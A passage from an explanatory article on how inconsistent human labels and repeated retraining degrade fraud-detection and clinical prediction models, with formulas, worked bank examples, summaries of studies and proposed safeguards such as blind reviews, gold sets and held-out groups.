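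That argument applies only to differences that someone can explain. The bank could let an office keep its own threshold if the office can show the costs behind it, and treat any remaining difference in how offices judge the cases they exchange as a habit to correct. It should also train its model on whether each payment turned out to be fraudulent, using cardholders' later complaints where it has them, and then apply the local thresholds to the model's risk estimates. The regions would then share the same estimates and differ only in how they act on them.

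Moderators can't always separate the two. For example, no later complaint will settle whether a prayer for a dead leader counts as praise for terrorism. If two regions are meant to answer differently, the difference has to be in the written policies.

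## What inconsistent labels do to a retrained model

How much wrong labels harm a retrained model depends on which cases reviewers mislabel as well as how many. Some errors shift the model's scores without changing how it ranks payments, while others cause it to miss a particular kind of fraud.

### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of label noise by what affects the chance of a wrong label:

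- Uniform noise: every case has the same chance of a wrong label. Reviewers produce it if they click the wrong button on 5% of payments, whatever the payment.
- Class-dependent noise: the chance depends only on the true answer. A reviewer who demands proof will dismiss many frauds but rarely confirm a genuine payment.
- Case-dependent noise: the chance depends on the details of the case. Reviewers might recognise stolen cards easily but miss frauds in which a criminal tricked the customer into paying.

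Offices with different standards produce case-dependent noise, since North and South contradict each other only on payments between North's 30% threshold and South's 70%.

### From the true fraud rate to the recorded one

Class-dependent noise has a simple formula. Take a group of similar payments and let p be the share that are fraudulent. Let a be the share of frauds that reviewers dismiss and b the share of genuine payments that they confirm. Correctly confirmed frauds then make up (1 − a) × p of the group, and wrongly confirmed genuine payments make up b × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

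recorded fraud rate = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = (1 − a − b) × p + b

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result and treats uniform noise as the special case where a and b are equal.

In the bank's earlier figures, a is 10% (40 of 400 frauds) and b is 5% (80 of 1,600 genuine payments). The recorded fraud rate is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.22, which gives the 440 fraud labels, of which 80 are wrong.

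*Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) gives a formula for the share of fraud labels that are wrong:

b × (1 − p) / recorded fraud rate = 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.22 ≈ 18%

This share rises steeply when fraud is rare, which is a serious problem for random audits. The bank's audit of 1,000 unflagged payments should contain about one fraud. If reviewers wrongly labelled 5% of the genuine payments as fraud, they would add about 50 false ones. Since each audited payment represents 98 payments, the bank would estimate that it had missed about 5,000 frauds instead of 100. Reviewers probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary-looking payments, but even an error rate of 0.5% would produce five false fraud labels for every real fraud. The bank should have a second person check every fraud that an audit finds, which would take little time because there are so few.

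### When only the threshold moves

As long as a + b is less than 1, a kind of payment that is more likely to be fraudulent than another will also be labeled fraud more often, given enough data. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) explains that the best classifier for such labels differs from the best one for correct labels only in its threshold. A bank that always reviews the 2,000 highest-scoring payments could therefore ignore this kind of noise, at least in theory.

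When a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information, and above 1, each label is evidence for the opposite answer. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with every label wrong. It got 0.5% of new digits right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to rule out the correct answer.

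A bank that acts on the score itself has to allow for the shift:

| True chance of fraud | Score learned from the bank's labels | Score learned with 10% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Uniform noise in the labels means every threshold except 50% has to change. With the bank's labels, South's 70% threshold should become 64.5%. If South keeps 70%, it will flag only payments with a true chance of fraud above 76%. A rule that blocks payments scoring above 90% would never block a payment.

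Reversing the formula recovers the true chance, a kind of correction that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) applies after training:

true chance of fraud = (score − b) / (1 − a − b)

The bank would have to estimate a and b from a gold set. With 200 genuine payments in that set, it should expect about 10 wrong confirmations but could easily see 4 to 16 by chance, so its estimate of b could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. This range hardly matters for a score of 70%, which corresponds to a true chance of about 76% or 77% at either end. But a score of 9% would correspond to a true chance of about 8% if b is 2%, and about 1% if b is 8%.

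Noise also increases the amount of data a model needs. The bank's labels shrink every difference in fraud rate between two groups of payments to 85% of its true size. For payments with a roughly even chance of fraud, detecting the smaller difference takes about 1.4 times as many examples (1 / 0.85²). Uniform noise of 20% raises this to 2.8 times, and 40% raises it to 25 times.

The theory also assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true pattern. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan's *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 proof that, with simple linear models, even uniform label noise can make a common family of training methods perform little better than guessing.

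### When the noise depends on the case

With case-dependent noise, a and b vary from payment to payment, which can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of one kind of payment are frauds in which a criminal tricked the customer, and 50% of another kind are frauds with stolen cards. If reviewers miss 30% of the first kind of fraud and make no other mistakes, the recorded fraud rates are 42% and 50%. The model then ranks the riskier payments lower, and moving the threshold can't correct this.

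Menon and colleagues worked out when label errors leave the ranking intact. Roughly, errors must become more common as the true chance of fraud approaches 50%, and must not depend on anything else. They consider this a reasonable model of human labeling, since people make the most mistakes on hard cases. Even then, the right threshold changes with the error rate unless it is 50%. If reviewers mislabel a share f of both the frauds and the genuine payments of some kind, the right threshold for that kind moves from t to t + f × (1 − 2t). North's 30% threshold would stay at 30% for payments that reviewers always label correctly but rise to 38% for those they mislabel 20% of the time, so no single threshold is right for both.

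Conflicting standards can blur the boundary or, worse, make some labels uninformative. If North and South each label half of the payments between their thresholds, a and b are both 50% for that group, so the labels carry no information about which of these payments are fraudulent. More labels from the same offices would not help, even if every reviewer applied their office's standard perfectly.

Errors near the boundary are also the hardest to find and remove, because similar borderline payments would have a mixture of labels even if every label were right. An obvious fraud labeled legitimate is easier to spot because hundreds of similar payments are labeled fraud.

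Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this difference on images. Their method looks for wrong labels by examining how a trained model would have to change to fit each label better. In one set of photographs with 100 categories, people had mislabeled 41% of the images. The method found 28% of the errors that named a closely related category and 54% of the others. In another test, the researchers deliberately changed some labels in a set covering 1,000 species. The method found 49% of the labels they had changed to a related species and 97% of those they had changed to a random one.

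Human errors tend to be of the harder kind. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that people's wrong labels often named the nearest other category, such as "horse" for a deer. If the bank deletes suspicious labels, it will therefore probably remove many slips and keep most of the contradictions between North and South. (Methods for removing noise belong with those for extracting usable labels from reviewers who disagree.)

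Labeling errors are even harder to correct when they outnumber the correct labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the example of wolves that people label as dogs more often than as wolves. A model that learns the most common label for these wolves will classify them as dogs, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

### Testing a model against noisy labels

The bank's test data normally comes from the same reviewers as its training data. Suppose it uses the 2,000 labeled flags to test two models. One is perfect and marks exactly the 400 real frauds. The other copies the reviewers and marks exactly the 440 payments they labeled as fraud. The 360 frauds that reviewers confirmed are the only payments in both groups:

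| Model | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the reviewers | 82% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The worse model scores higher on the test. Retraining can move a model towards the second row, because it trains the model to predict what reviewers will say, including their regular mistakes. Reviewers who saw the old model's scores may also have adopted some of its errors, which puts any new model that corrects those errors at a disadvantage.

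If a model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, the better model usually still scores higher on the test, but the test understates the improvement. Measured precision then follows the same formula as the recorded fraud rate, 0.85 × true precision + 0.05. An improvement from 80% to 90% would appear as an improvement from 73% to 81.5%, which is easier to mistake for luck.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) found signs of this problem in its own test. The tested model answers multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. Language models wrote both the messages and the labels. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On those items, the tested model's answers differed from the labels 40% of the time, compared with 12% elsewhere. Some of those answers may have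 been correct but marked wrong, though the disputed items may also have been harder.

The bank could have a second reviewer recheck every test case where either model's output differs from the label. Rechecking only the new model's apparent errors would bias the comparison toward the new model, because only that model could gain from corrections.

### General patterns first, errors later

A large neural network can eventually fit almost every label it trains on, including the wrong ones, but it often learns the general pattern first. Each example changes the network's weights to better fit its own label. Correct labels on similar cases change the weights in much the same way, so their effects add up, while the effects of scattered wrong labels largely cancel out. Once the network has learned the pattern, the correctly labeled examples produce little error and barely change the weights. Most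 of the remaining error comes from the wrong labels, which the network then fits one by one using details peculiar to each case.

Baygorrea and Gomes tracked this process in a small network trained on digits with artificial label errors, using a measure that is highest when predictions are neither pure guesses nor certain. When up to 40% of the labels were wrong, the measure peaked before the network began to memorise the errors. Stopping training at the peak worked about as well as established stopping rules at these error rates, but did much worse when 60% or more of the labels were wrong.

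Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small language models on two reasoning tasks, one of which was adding four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all of the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. After 5,000 steps, it began giving the recorded wrong answers instead, and eventually it reproduced nearly all of them.

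The network still got new sums right. Du and colleagues found that even for the memorised errors, the middle layers often computed the correct digit before the last layer replaced it. This may explain why a few scattered errors do little harm to other cases, since the network stores them as exceptions to a rule it still uses.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic and updated the weights only after each full pass through the data. These networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones, as did a network trained the same way on digits. Most training updates the weights after each small batch, so the result may not apply to most systems, but it shows that the order depends on the training method.

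The more important exception for inconsistent standards is that wrong labels may not be scattered. If South habitually dismisses large payments to one airline, those dismissals form a consistent pattern. The network would probably learn that pattern early, along with the true ones, so stopping training early would not remove it.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. Many companies now fine-tune instead, which means giving further training to a model that has already learned from a large general collection of text or images. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned image models also learned general patterns first, but the useful period was short. The table compares the share of labels that were wrong with the share the model disagreed with:

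| Training labels | Wrong labels | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, combined human labels | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 10 categories, worst human labels | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| 100 categories, human labels | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 categories, correct labels | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

After two passes, the model's disagreements were a good guide to the amount of noise in the first three rows. After 40 passes, the model had memorised nearly every error. In the last row, all the labels were correct, but the model disagreed with almost 9% of them because it had not learned those categories yet, so an early disagreement does not always mean the label is wrong.

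Memorisation lowered accuracy in these experiments. When Li and colleagues removed the labels their method had marked as wrong and retrained, accuracy on new images rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 noisy datasets and models.

Language models vary widely in how much noise they tolerate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three older models to decide whether a review was positive or negative after flipping some of the labels at random:

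| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Qwen2 did little better than chance with 40% of its labels flipped, even though most labels were still right, which in theory leaves the best decision unchanged. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, probably because of random differences between runs, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

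Randomly flipped labels also do less harm than real mistakes. The same paper cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an earlier language model, performed well despite artificial noise but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

In Khan and Misri's experiments, a model fine-tuned on correct labels was right 86.9% of the time. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, while errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7. But when they replaced 20% of the labels with the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. It fell by about as much when they trained the model on only a fifth of the data, correctly labeled.

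Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once, and they can't tell whether the extra damage occurred because the wrong labels were plausible or because they all pointed to the same option. Wrong labels are likely to have both traits when an office has its own standard, so tests with random errors probably understate the harm from inconsistent reviewers.

Starting from a pretrained model also weakens some defences against label noise. One older method trains two networks from different random starting points and has each pick out likely correct labels for the other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptRM* that two copies of a pretrained model start with identical weights, so they soon become similar and provide less of a check on each other's choices.

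### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Artificial errors can't fully show what happens when experts disagree in good faith. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 patient records. Each record contained six measurements: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the concentration of oxygen supplied, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants rated each patient from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38.

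The researchers trained a separate random forest model on each consultant's ratings. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between two models was only 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed slightly more about patients who died (0.28) than about those who left alive (0.21).

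The models reproduced their consultants' rating patterns. One consultant gave 2 of the 60 patients a C and 6 an E, while another gave 22 a C and only 1 an E. In Bern, the first consultant's model rated 1.4% of records C and 11.2% E, while the second's rated 12.5% C and 1.5% E. Both consultants had rated consistently enough for a model to predict their ratings well, so their disagreement is more likely to reflect different standards than carelessness. A hospital that trained its system on one consultant's labels would adopt that person's standard, perhaps without knowing it.

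Sylolypavan and colleagues then compared two ways of combining the ratings. The first took the majority vote of all 11 consultants for each patient. The second used only the consultants whose ratings were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's ratings could predict the rest with an F1 above 0.7. The consultants' scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. On the Bern records, the model trained on the full majority vote had an F1 of 0.254, and the one trained on the learnable consultants' vote had an F1 of 0.438. The second model also beat almost all the individual consultants' models.

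The difference is large, but the test makes it hard to interpret. A model got credit only for giving an A to a patient who left alive or an E to a patient who died. Half the patients left alive, so a model that rated everyone A would have scored 0.50, higher than both.

The test also favours people who use extreme ratings. A majority vote may replace scattered As and Es with middle ratings, which could never count as correct here. The consultants with highly learnable ratings included the two whose models correctly recognised the most discharges. Another of the study's tests supports this explanation. It averaged each model's ratings over a patient's last five hours and counted anything from A to C as predicting discharge. On that test, the vote based on highly learnable ratings was only slightly better than the full majority vote.

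Discharge and death are also imperfect measures of how ill a patient is at a given moment. Someone rated B may be well enough to move to an ordinary ward, and many patients rated E on arrival recover. The consultants had rated severity from a single hour's measurements, and nobody had asked them to predict the next hour.

Sixty cases are very few for learning five categories from six measurements. One consultant gave only one E, so the model trained on that consultant's ratings had a single example of the most serious condition. Some of the disagreement between models could therefore come from unstable training rather than from differences between the consultants. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models performed poorly and call for a larger study with more balanced ratings.

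Choosing experts by how easily a model can learn their ratings is risky. If a consultant rated all 60 patients C, a model could learn those ratings perfectly, but they would be useless. A consultant who considered subtle combinations of measurements might seem inconsistent because a model had too few examples to learn the pattern. The researchers also argue that there may be no "super expert" whose labels are always best, because the most learnable ratings did not reliably produce the best models. That evidence is indirect, since the data was anonymous and the researchers did not know which consultants were senior.

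The finding that consultants' differences carried over into their models is more convincing than the advice on how to combine the ratings. Asking each consultant to rate some patients twice would show how much of the disagreement came from individual consultants rating inconsistently. Having a new panel rate some of the Bern records would test the models on the task they were trained for.

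## How errors build up over repeated retraining

The models tested in Bern learned each consultant's standard once. In a working review loop, models are retrained repeatedly, and each version can learn the previous version's mistakes. For example, the bank's model wrongly flags a donation to a new charity. A busy reviewer accepts the flag, the database stores the donation as fraud, and the next model gives similar donations higher fraud scores. The higher scores then give reviewers even more reason to accept the flags.

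### An illustrative equation

A simple equation, with invented numbers, shows how this can build up:

next error = d × current error + (1 − d) × reviewer error + m

Here d is deference, the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the model's answer. In the rest, the reviewer judges independently and makes mistakes of their own. The last term, m, is the error each update adds, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods or the model has too few examples of a rare kind of payment.

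The error stops changing when the next error equals the current one, which happens at

settled error = reviewer error + m / (1 − d)

With a reviewer error of 5% and an m of 2%, a model that starts with an error of 7% develops like this:

| Deference (d) | Error after five updates | Settled error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 12.4% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 25% |

If m is zero, the error settles at 5% for any d below 1, and deference only slows the correction. A model that starts at 20% error loses half of its excess error in one update when d is 0.5, but needs about three updates when d is 0.8. Deference raises the settled error only when each update adds new error, because deferential reviewers let most of it through. For every 2 percentage points added, 1.6 remain after the next update when d is 0.8.

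The equation assumes that every training label comes from a reviewer, that the bank trains only on the latest labels, and that the model reproduces all the errors in them. It also assumes that d and m stay constant and that reviewers defer equally often whether the model is right or wrong. Real systems have some protections the equation leaves out, such as older labels, cardholders' complaints and reviewers who grow suspicious of a failing model. But an average error of 15% could mean that the model is nearly always wrong about one small group of customers.

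The bank might not notice the problem. At a deference of 0.8, reviewers judge only a fifth of the payments independently. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they disagree with it on 18.5% of those, or 3.7% of all payments. A bank that measured its model by counting disputes would estimate its error rate at 3.7% when it was 15%.

### False alarms in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop with the records of 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston. About 10% of the patients died. They trained a model to predict these deaths and retrained it repeatedly as new patients arrived. Later medical studies build on their work.

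They assumed that a false prediction of death could come true, because doctors who believed it might switch the patient from treatment to palliative care. A patient who would have survived could then die and be recorded as a death in the next training set. This changes the training labels in the same way as a reviewer accepting a false flag, except that the patient really dies. When the model missed a death, the label stayed correct because the patient died anyway.

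The first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. If doctors trusted it completely, 1,000 new patients would add 100 correct death labels and 180 false ones to the training data. After each update, the researchers chose a new threshold to keep the false positive rate at 20%, but they had to use the corrupted labels to do so. On test patients with uncorrupted labels, the false positive rate kept rising.

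AUROC hardly changed in the same test, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, and the false labels had mainly shifted the cut-off between predicted deaths and predicted survivors. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the damage.

A model that kept learning from correct labels did better than one trained on the earliest years and never updated, which in turn did better than one that learned through the loop. Retraining on only the past year's patients was among the worst choices, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it for keeping up with change. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage.

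The researchers also varied the doctors' trust:

- With constant trust, doctors followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgment. The false positive rate rose much more slowly than with complete trust. The doctors' own false positive rate made little difference, whereas reviewer error counts in full in the equation above.
- With conditional trust, doctors relied on the model less as its false positive rate on the original, correct data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, whose threshold rose so much that it looked better on the old data while it got worse on new patients.

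Three remedies deleted doubtful labels before retraining. Dropping every new case the model had flagged worked best, almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. Dropping recorded deaths at random until their share returned to its earlier level did nearly as well. Dropping the flagged cases the model was least confident about did worse than dropping at random.

The bank couldn't simply copy the best remedy. All 440 of its monthly fraud labels come from flagged payments, so it would have to discard every label its reviewers had confirmed as fraud and rely on audits and late complaints for new ones.

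Adam and colleagues also proposed a warning sign: a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. Such a rise can mean that predictions are creating the labels, even though it looks like an improvement. For a model trained on only 100 patients, the test detected the loop after just 40 new patients, but this was too late because the false positive rate had already risen from 5% to 25%.

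### Thresholds, model size and human correction

A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined the choices that engineers control. It used the intensive care records and data on income and credit risk. In most experiments, every false positive became a label, which the researchers describe as a worst case.

On the intensive care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A slightly more cautious threshold had a somewhat lower initial F1 but wrongly flagged only 9%, and the model using it performed better on average after a few years of updates. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because they could memorise more of the false labels. At 10%, model size made no clear difference.

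Updating more often did more harm when each update discarded the oldest cases, because false labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data. It did no extra harm if the team kept all its old data.

Human correction helped more than the number of corrected labels would suggest. In one comparison, a model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors and people corrected a random half of those errors, while another model wrongly flagged 10% and nobody corrected its errors. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the first deteriorated much less. Raising a threshold removes only the borderline errors, while random correction also removes some of the confident ones.

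Software was poor at finding the false labels afterwards. On the credit data, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. Dropping all flagged cases was again the best remedy. Adjusting the training for the known false positive rate was an alternative that took little extra work, and it helped on the intensive care data but less on the income data.

These are simulations, but the loop has probably occurred in practice. Adam and colleagues cite Malik's analysis of Zillow, a property website whose published price estimates influence what people pay. Malik found that the company's model amplified pricing errors, particularly when its estimates were too high.

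### When a correct warning looks false

A successful warning can also produce a misleading label. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient's kidneys are about to fail, and doctors treat the patient in time. The record then shows a warning with no kidney failure, just as it would after a false alarm.

When reviewers accept a false alarm, the next model learns to flag more cases of that kind. A successful intervention has the opposite effect, because the label correctly records that the outcome did not happen. To train the model correctly, the label would need to record what would have happened without the warning.

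This second problem affects predictions of future events. A payment is fraudulent or genuine whatever the bank does next, so a careful reviewer's verdict avoids the problem. The bank would create the problem if it stopped a payment and then recorded it as genuine because the cardholder did not complain.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses flu vaccination to illustrate how retraining can introduce errors. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a model trained on the new data predicts a low risk, which makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

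Repeated updates can make a score swing back and forth. For example, suppose a patient has an untreated risk of 50%, and each point of the score prompts enough treatment to lower the risk by two-thirds of a point. The first model gives a score of 50%, so treatment reduces the risk to 17%. The second model is trained on that reduced risk and gives a score of 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. The next scores are 39%, 24% and 34%, and they gradually settle at 30%. If each point of the score lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 50% and 0% indefinitely. Liley and colleagues prove that scores can either settle or keep alternating, depending on how strongly treatment responds to the score.

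A stable score can still be a poor one. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out that when the untreated risk is 50%, a score of 30% prompts milder treatment than that risk would justify.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) estimated the damage from retraining by simulating care for 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings saved the patient. After one retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The model still caught 90% of deaths, but the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. Performance levelled off after two or three updates.

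That is a surprisingly large effect for so few changed labels, and successful warnings may not fully explain it. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, and that those patients would die. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, then among 1,000 patients, warnings would prevent four or five deaths and neglect would cause about four. Training on deaths among the patients who looked safest could make a model's predictions much worse.

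A successful model can also make data less suitable for training another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that prevented kidney injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model trained on those records to predict deaths produced more false alarms, although its AUROC fell by at most 0.03.

Even a model that nobody retrains can seem to get worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports that the measured performance of an unchanged model fell as simulated treatment became more frequent and effective. The paper corrects for this by estimating how many outcomes the model's alerts prevented. If 30 of 100 patients with an alert deteriorate, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents another 20 from deteriorating, measured precision is 30%, even though 50 of the alerts were right. The method recovered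 the true figures in simulation. In a real hospital, it depends on knowing why some patients received treatment and others didn't, and no test can confirm that the records contain all the reasons.

### CHARTwatch

The CHARTwatch model has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. For their 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues used surveys and patient charts to follow up 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

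The researchers then simulated retraining with different rates of successful intervention. A rate of 10% matched CHARTwatch best, and each retraining reduced AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate seemed to help.

The deployment therefore supports the direction of the earlier simulations but suggests a much smaller effect. Vaid and colleagues found a loss of almost 10% after one retraining with half the rate of successful warnings. The difference may come from their assumption about neglect or from the patients and models involved.

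The poster is limited evidence. The retraining was simulated to help decide whether to retrain CHARTwatch at all. The 10% rate depends on judgments about what would have happened without an alert. Even if exactly ten of the 100 alerts had prevented a deterioration, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. No full paper appears to have followed. The analysis also concerns successful warnings, so it can't show whether accepted false alarms build up in real hospitals as Adam and colleagues predict.

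### Updates that change individual predictions

A model update can change many individual predictions while overall accuracy stays the same. At the bank, this could create contradictory labels even if the reviewers' standard never changed. If the old model scores a type of payment at 80 and the new one scores it at 40, reviewers who defer to the score may confirm such payments before the update and dismiss them afterward.

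*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictions changed when models were updated, using data from 496 children and young adults with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would have more than three severe episodes of high blood sugar. Up to 7% of the predictions flipped from one update to the next. Retraining on all past data gave the most consistent predictions, while retraining on only the latest batch gave less consistent ones and widened differences between groups.

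Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, a difference that did not show up in overall AUROC. But the best models had an average AUROC of only about 0.65, and weak models may have many borderline predictions that flip easily.

New types of data can cause larger shifts. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency visits at one hospital and 100,000 at another. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which some patients didn't have yet. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list for likely admission. The table shows the share of admitted patients without laboratory results who made the list:

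| Hospital | Retrained on the old data types | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The updated model caught more admitted patients overall, so it would have scored better on the usual measures. But among admitted patients without test results, the share who made the list fell by more than three-quarters at both hospitals. There is some reason to rank untested patients lower, because doctors order tests more often for sicker patients. Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the drop, with almost no drawback. The bank could face the same problem if it added data about customers' phones, because it would have none for people who pay by other means.

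### Safeguards

The most direct protection against accepted errors is to collect some labels from reviewers who can't see the score. In the equation, if reviewers judge a random quarter of payments this way, effective deference falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the error settles at 10% instead of 15%. Training only on that quarter would lower the error to 7%, if the smaller training set didn't increase m. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions both before and after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients.

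A protected gold set shows whether the error is growing. Experts should label it without seeing any model's answer, and nobody should use it for training or for choosing settings. It also has to be large enough to detect the change. With d at 0.8, the first update in the example raises the error from 7% to 8.6%. A gold set of 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.8 points at that level, so the rise after one update could easily look like chance, while the rise to 12.4% after five updates would be obvious. Bilionis and colleagues tested every version on the same patients, since a change in performance on new patients may only mean that those patients are harder to predict. Because fraud changes, the bank would also need to test its models on newer cases and report those results separately.

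The record for each case should include the model version that produced the score, who saw the score and whether anyone acted on it, because these details show which labels a model may have influenced. Without them, Vaid and colleagues warn, a hospital may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction from future training data. Giving the next model an input that shows someone acted on a warning is less reliable. In their simulations, models relied too heavily on this input and performed worse on later patients.

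Holding out some cases keeps successful interventions from distorting the training data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing some people at random to receive usual care without a score, then training the next model on them. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors could still give aspirin to women in the held-out group who they thought needed it, but they would decide without a score. Training on women who were scored but not treated would not be enough, because doctors would have left mostly low-risk women untreated.

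The held-out group bears a burden for everyone else's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this is often fairer than it sounds, because the alternative is an inaccurate score for everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total burden can be kept to growing with the two-thirds power of the population. Eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total burden, or half as much per patient. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a score may put patients at risk once it has become part of standard care. The case for a held-out group is therefore strongest when the score is new or its benefit is still uncertain.

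Before each release, the team can run the old and new models on the same protected cases and count the answers that changed in each direction. Siddappa and colleagues use two measures based on pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. The first is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly, and the second is the share of its incorrectly ordered pairs that the new model corrects. A copy of the old model would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The team should also calculate both measures separately for cases that lack a newly added type of data.

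Comparing a new model only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. In the example with d at 0.8, no single update raises the error by more than 1.6 points. If the bank accepted any model within two points of its predecessor, every update would pass as the error rose from 7% to 15%. The bank should also keep the original model and run it on the same protected cases each time.

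## Extracting usable labels from reviewers who disagree

Blind reviews and held-out cases can keep an old model's errors out of the next model's labels, but the bank still needs a way to label payments on which two careful reviewers disagree. It could send every such payment to a senior colleague, which is expensive, or use statistics to extract more information from the verdicts it already has.

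### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine several verdicts is to take the majority. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 20% of payments, the majority will be wrong on 10.4%, so voting roughly halves the error rate.

Voting works less well when one reviewer is much better than the others. Suppose three reviewers judge each flagged payment. Reviewer A catches 90% of frauds and clears 95% of genuine payments, while B and C each catch 60% and clear 80%. Their majority verdict catches 79% of frauds and clears just over 94% of genuine payments, so the bank would do better on both counts by using A's verdicts alone.

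Bayes' rule takes the reviewers' abilities into account. Say A calls a payment fraud and the other two call it genuine. The bank multiplies the starting chance of each answer by the chance that the three reviewers would respond as they did:

fraud: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0288

genuine: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0256

The chance of fraud is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0256), or about 53%, although two of the three reviewers said the payment was genuine. The same calculation covers every other combination:

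| Who says fraud | Majority verdict | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Fraud | 98% |
| A and one other | Fraud | 87% |
| Only A | Genuine | 53% |
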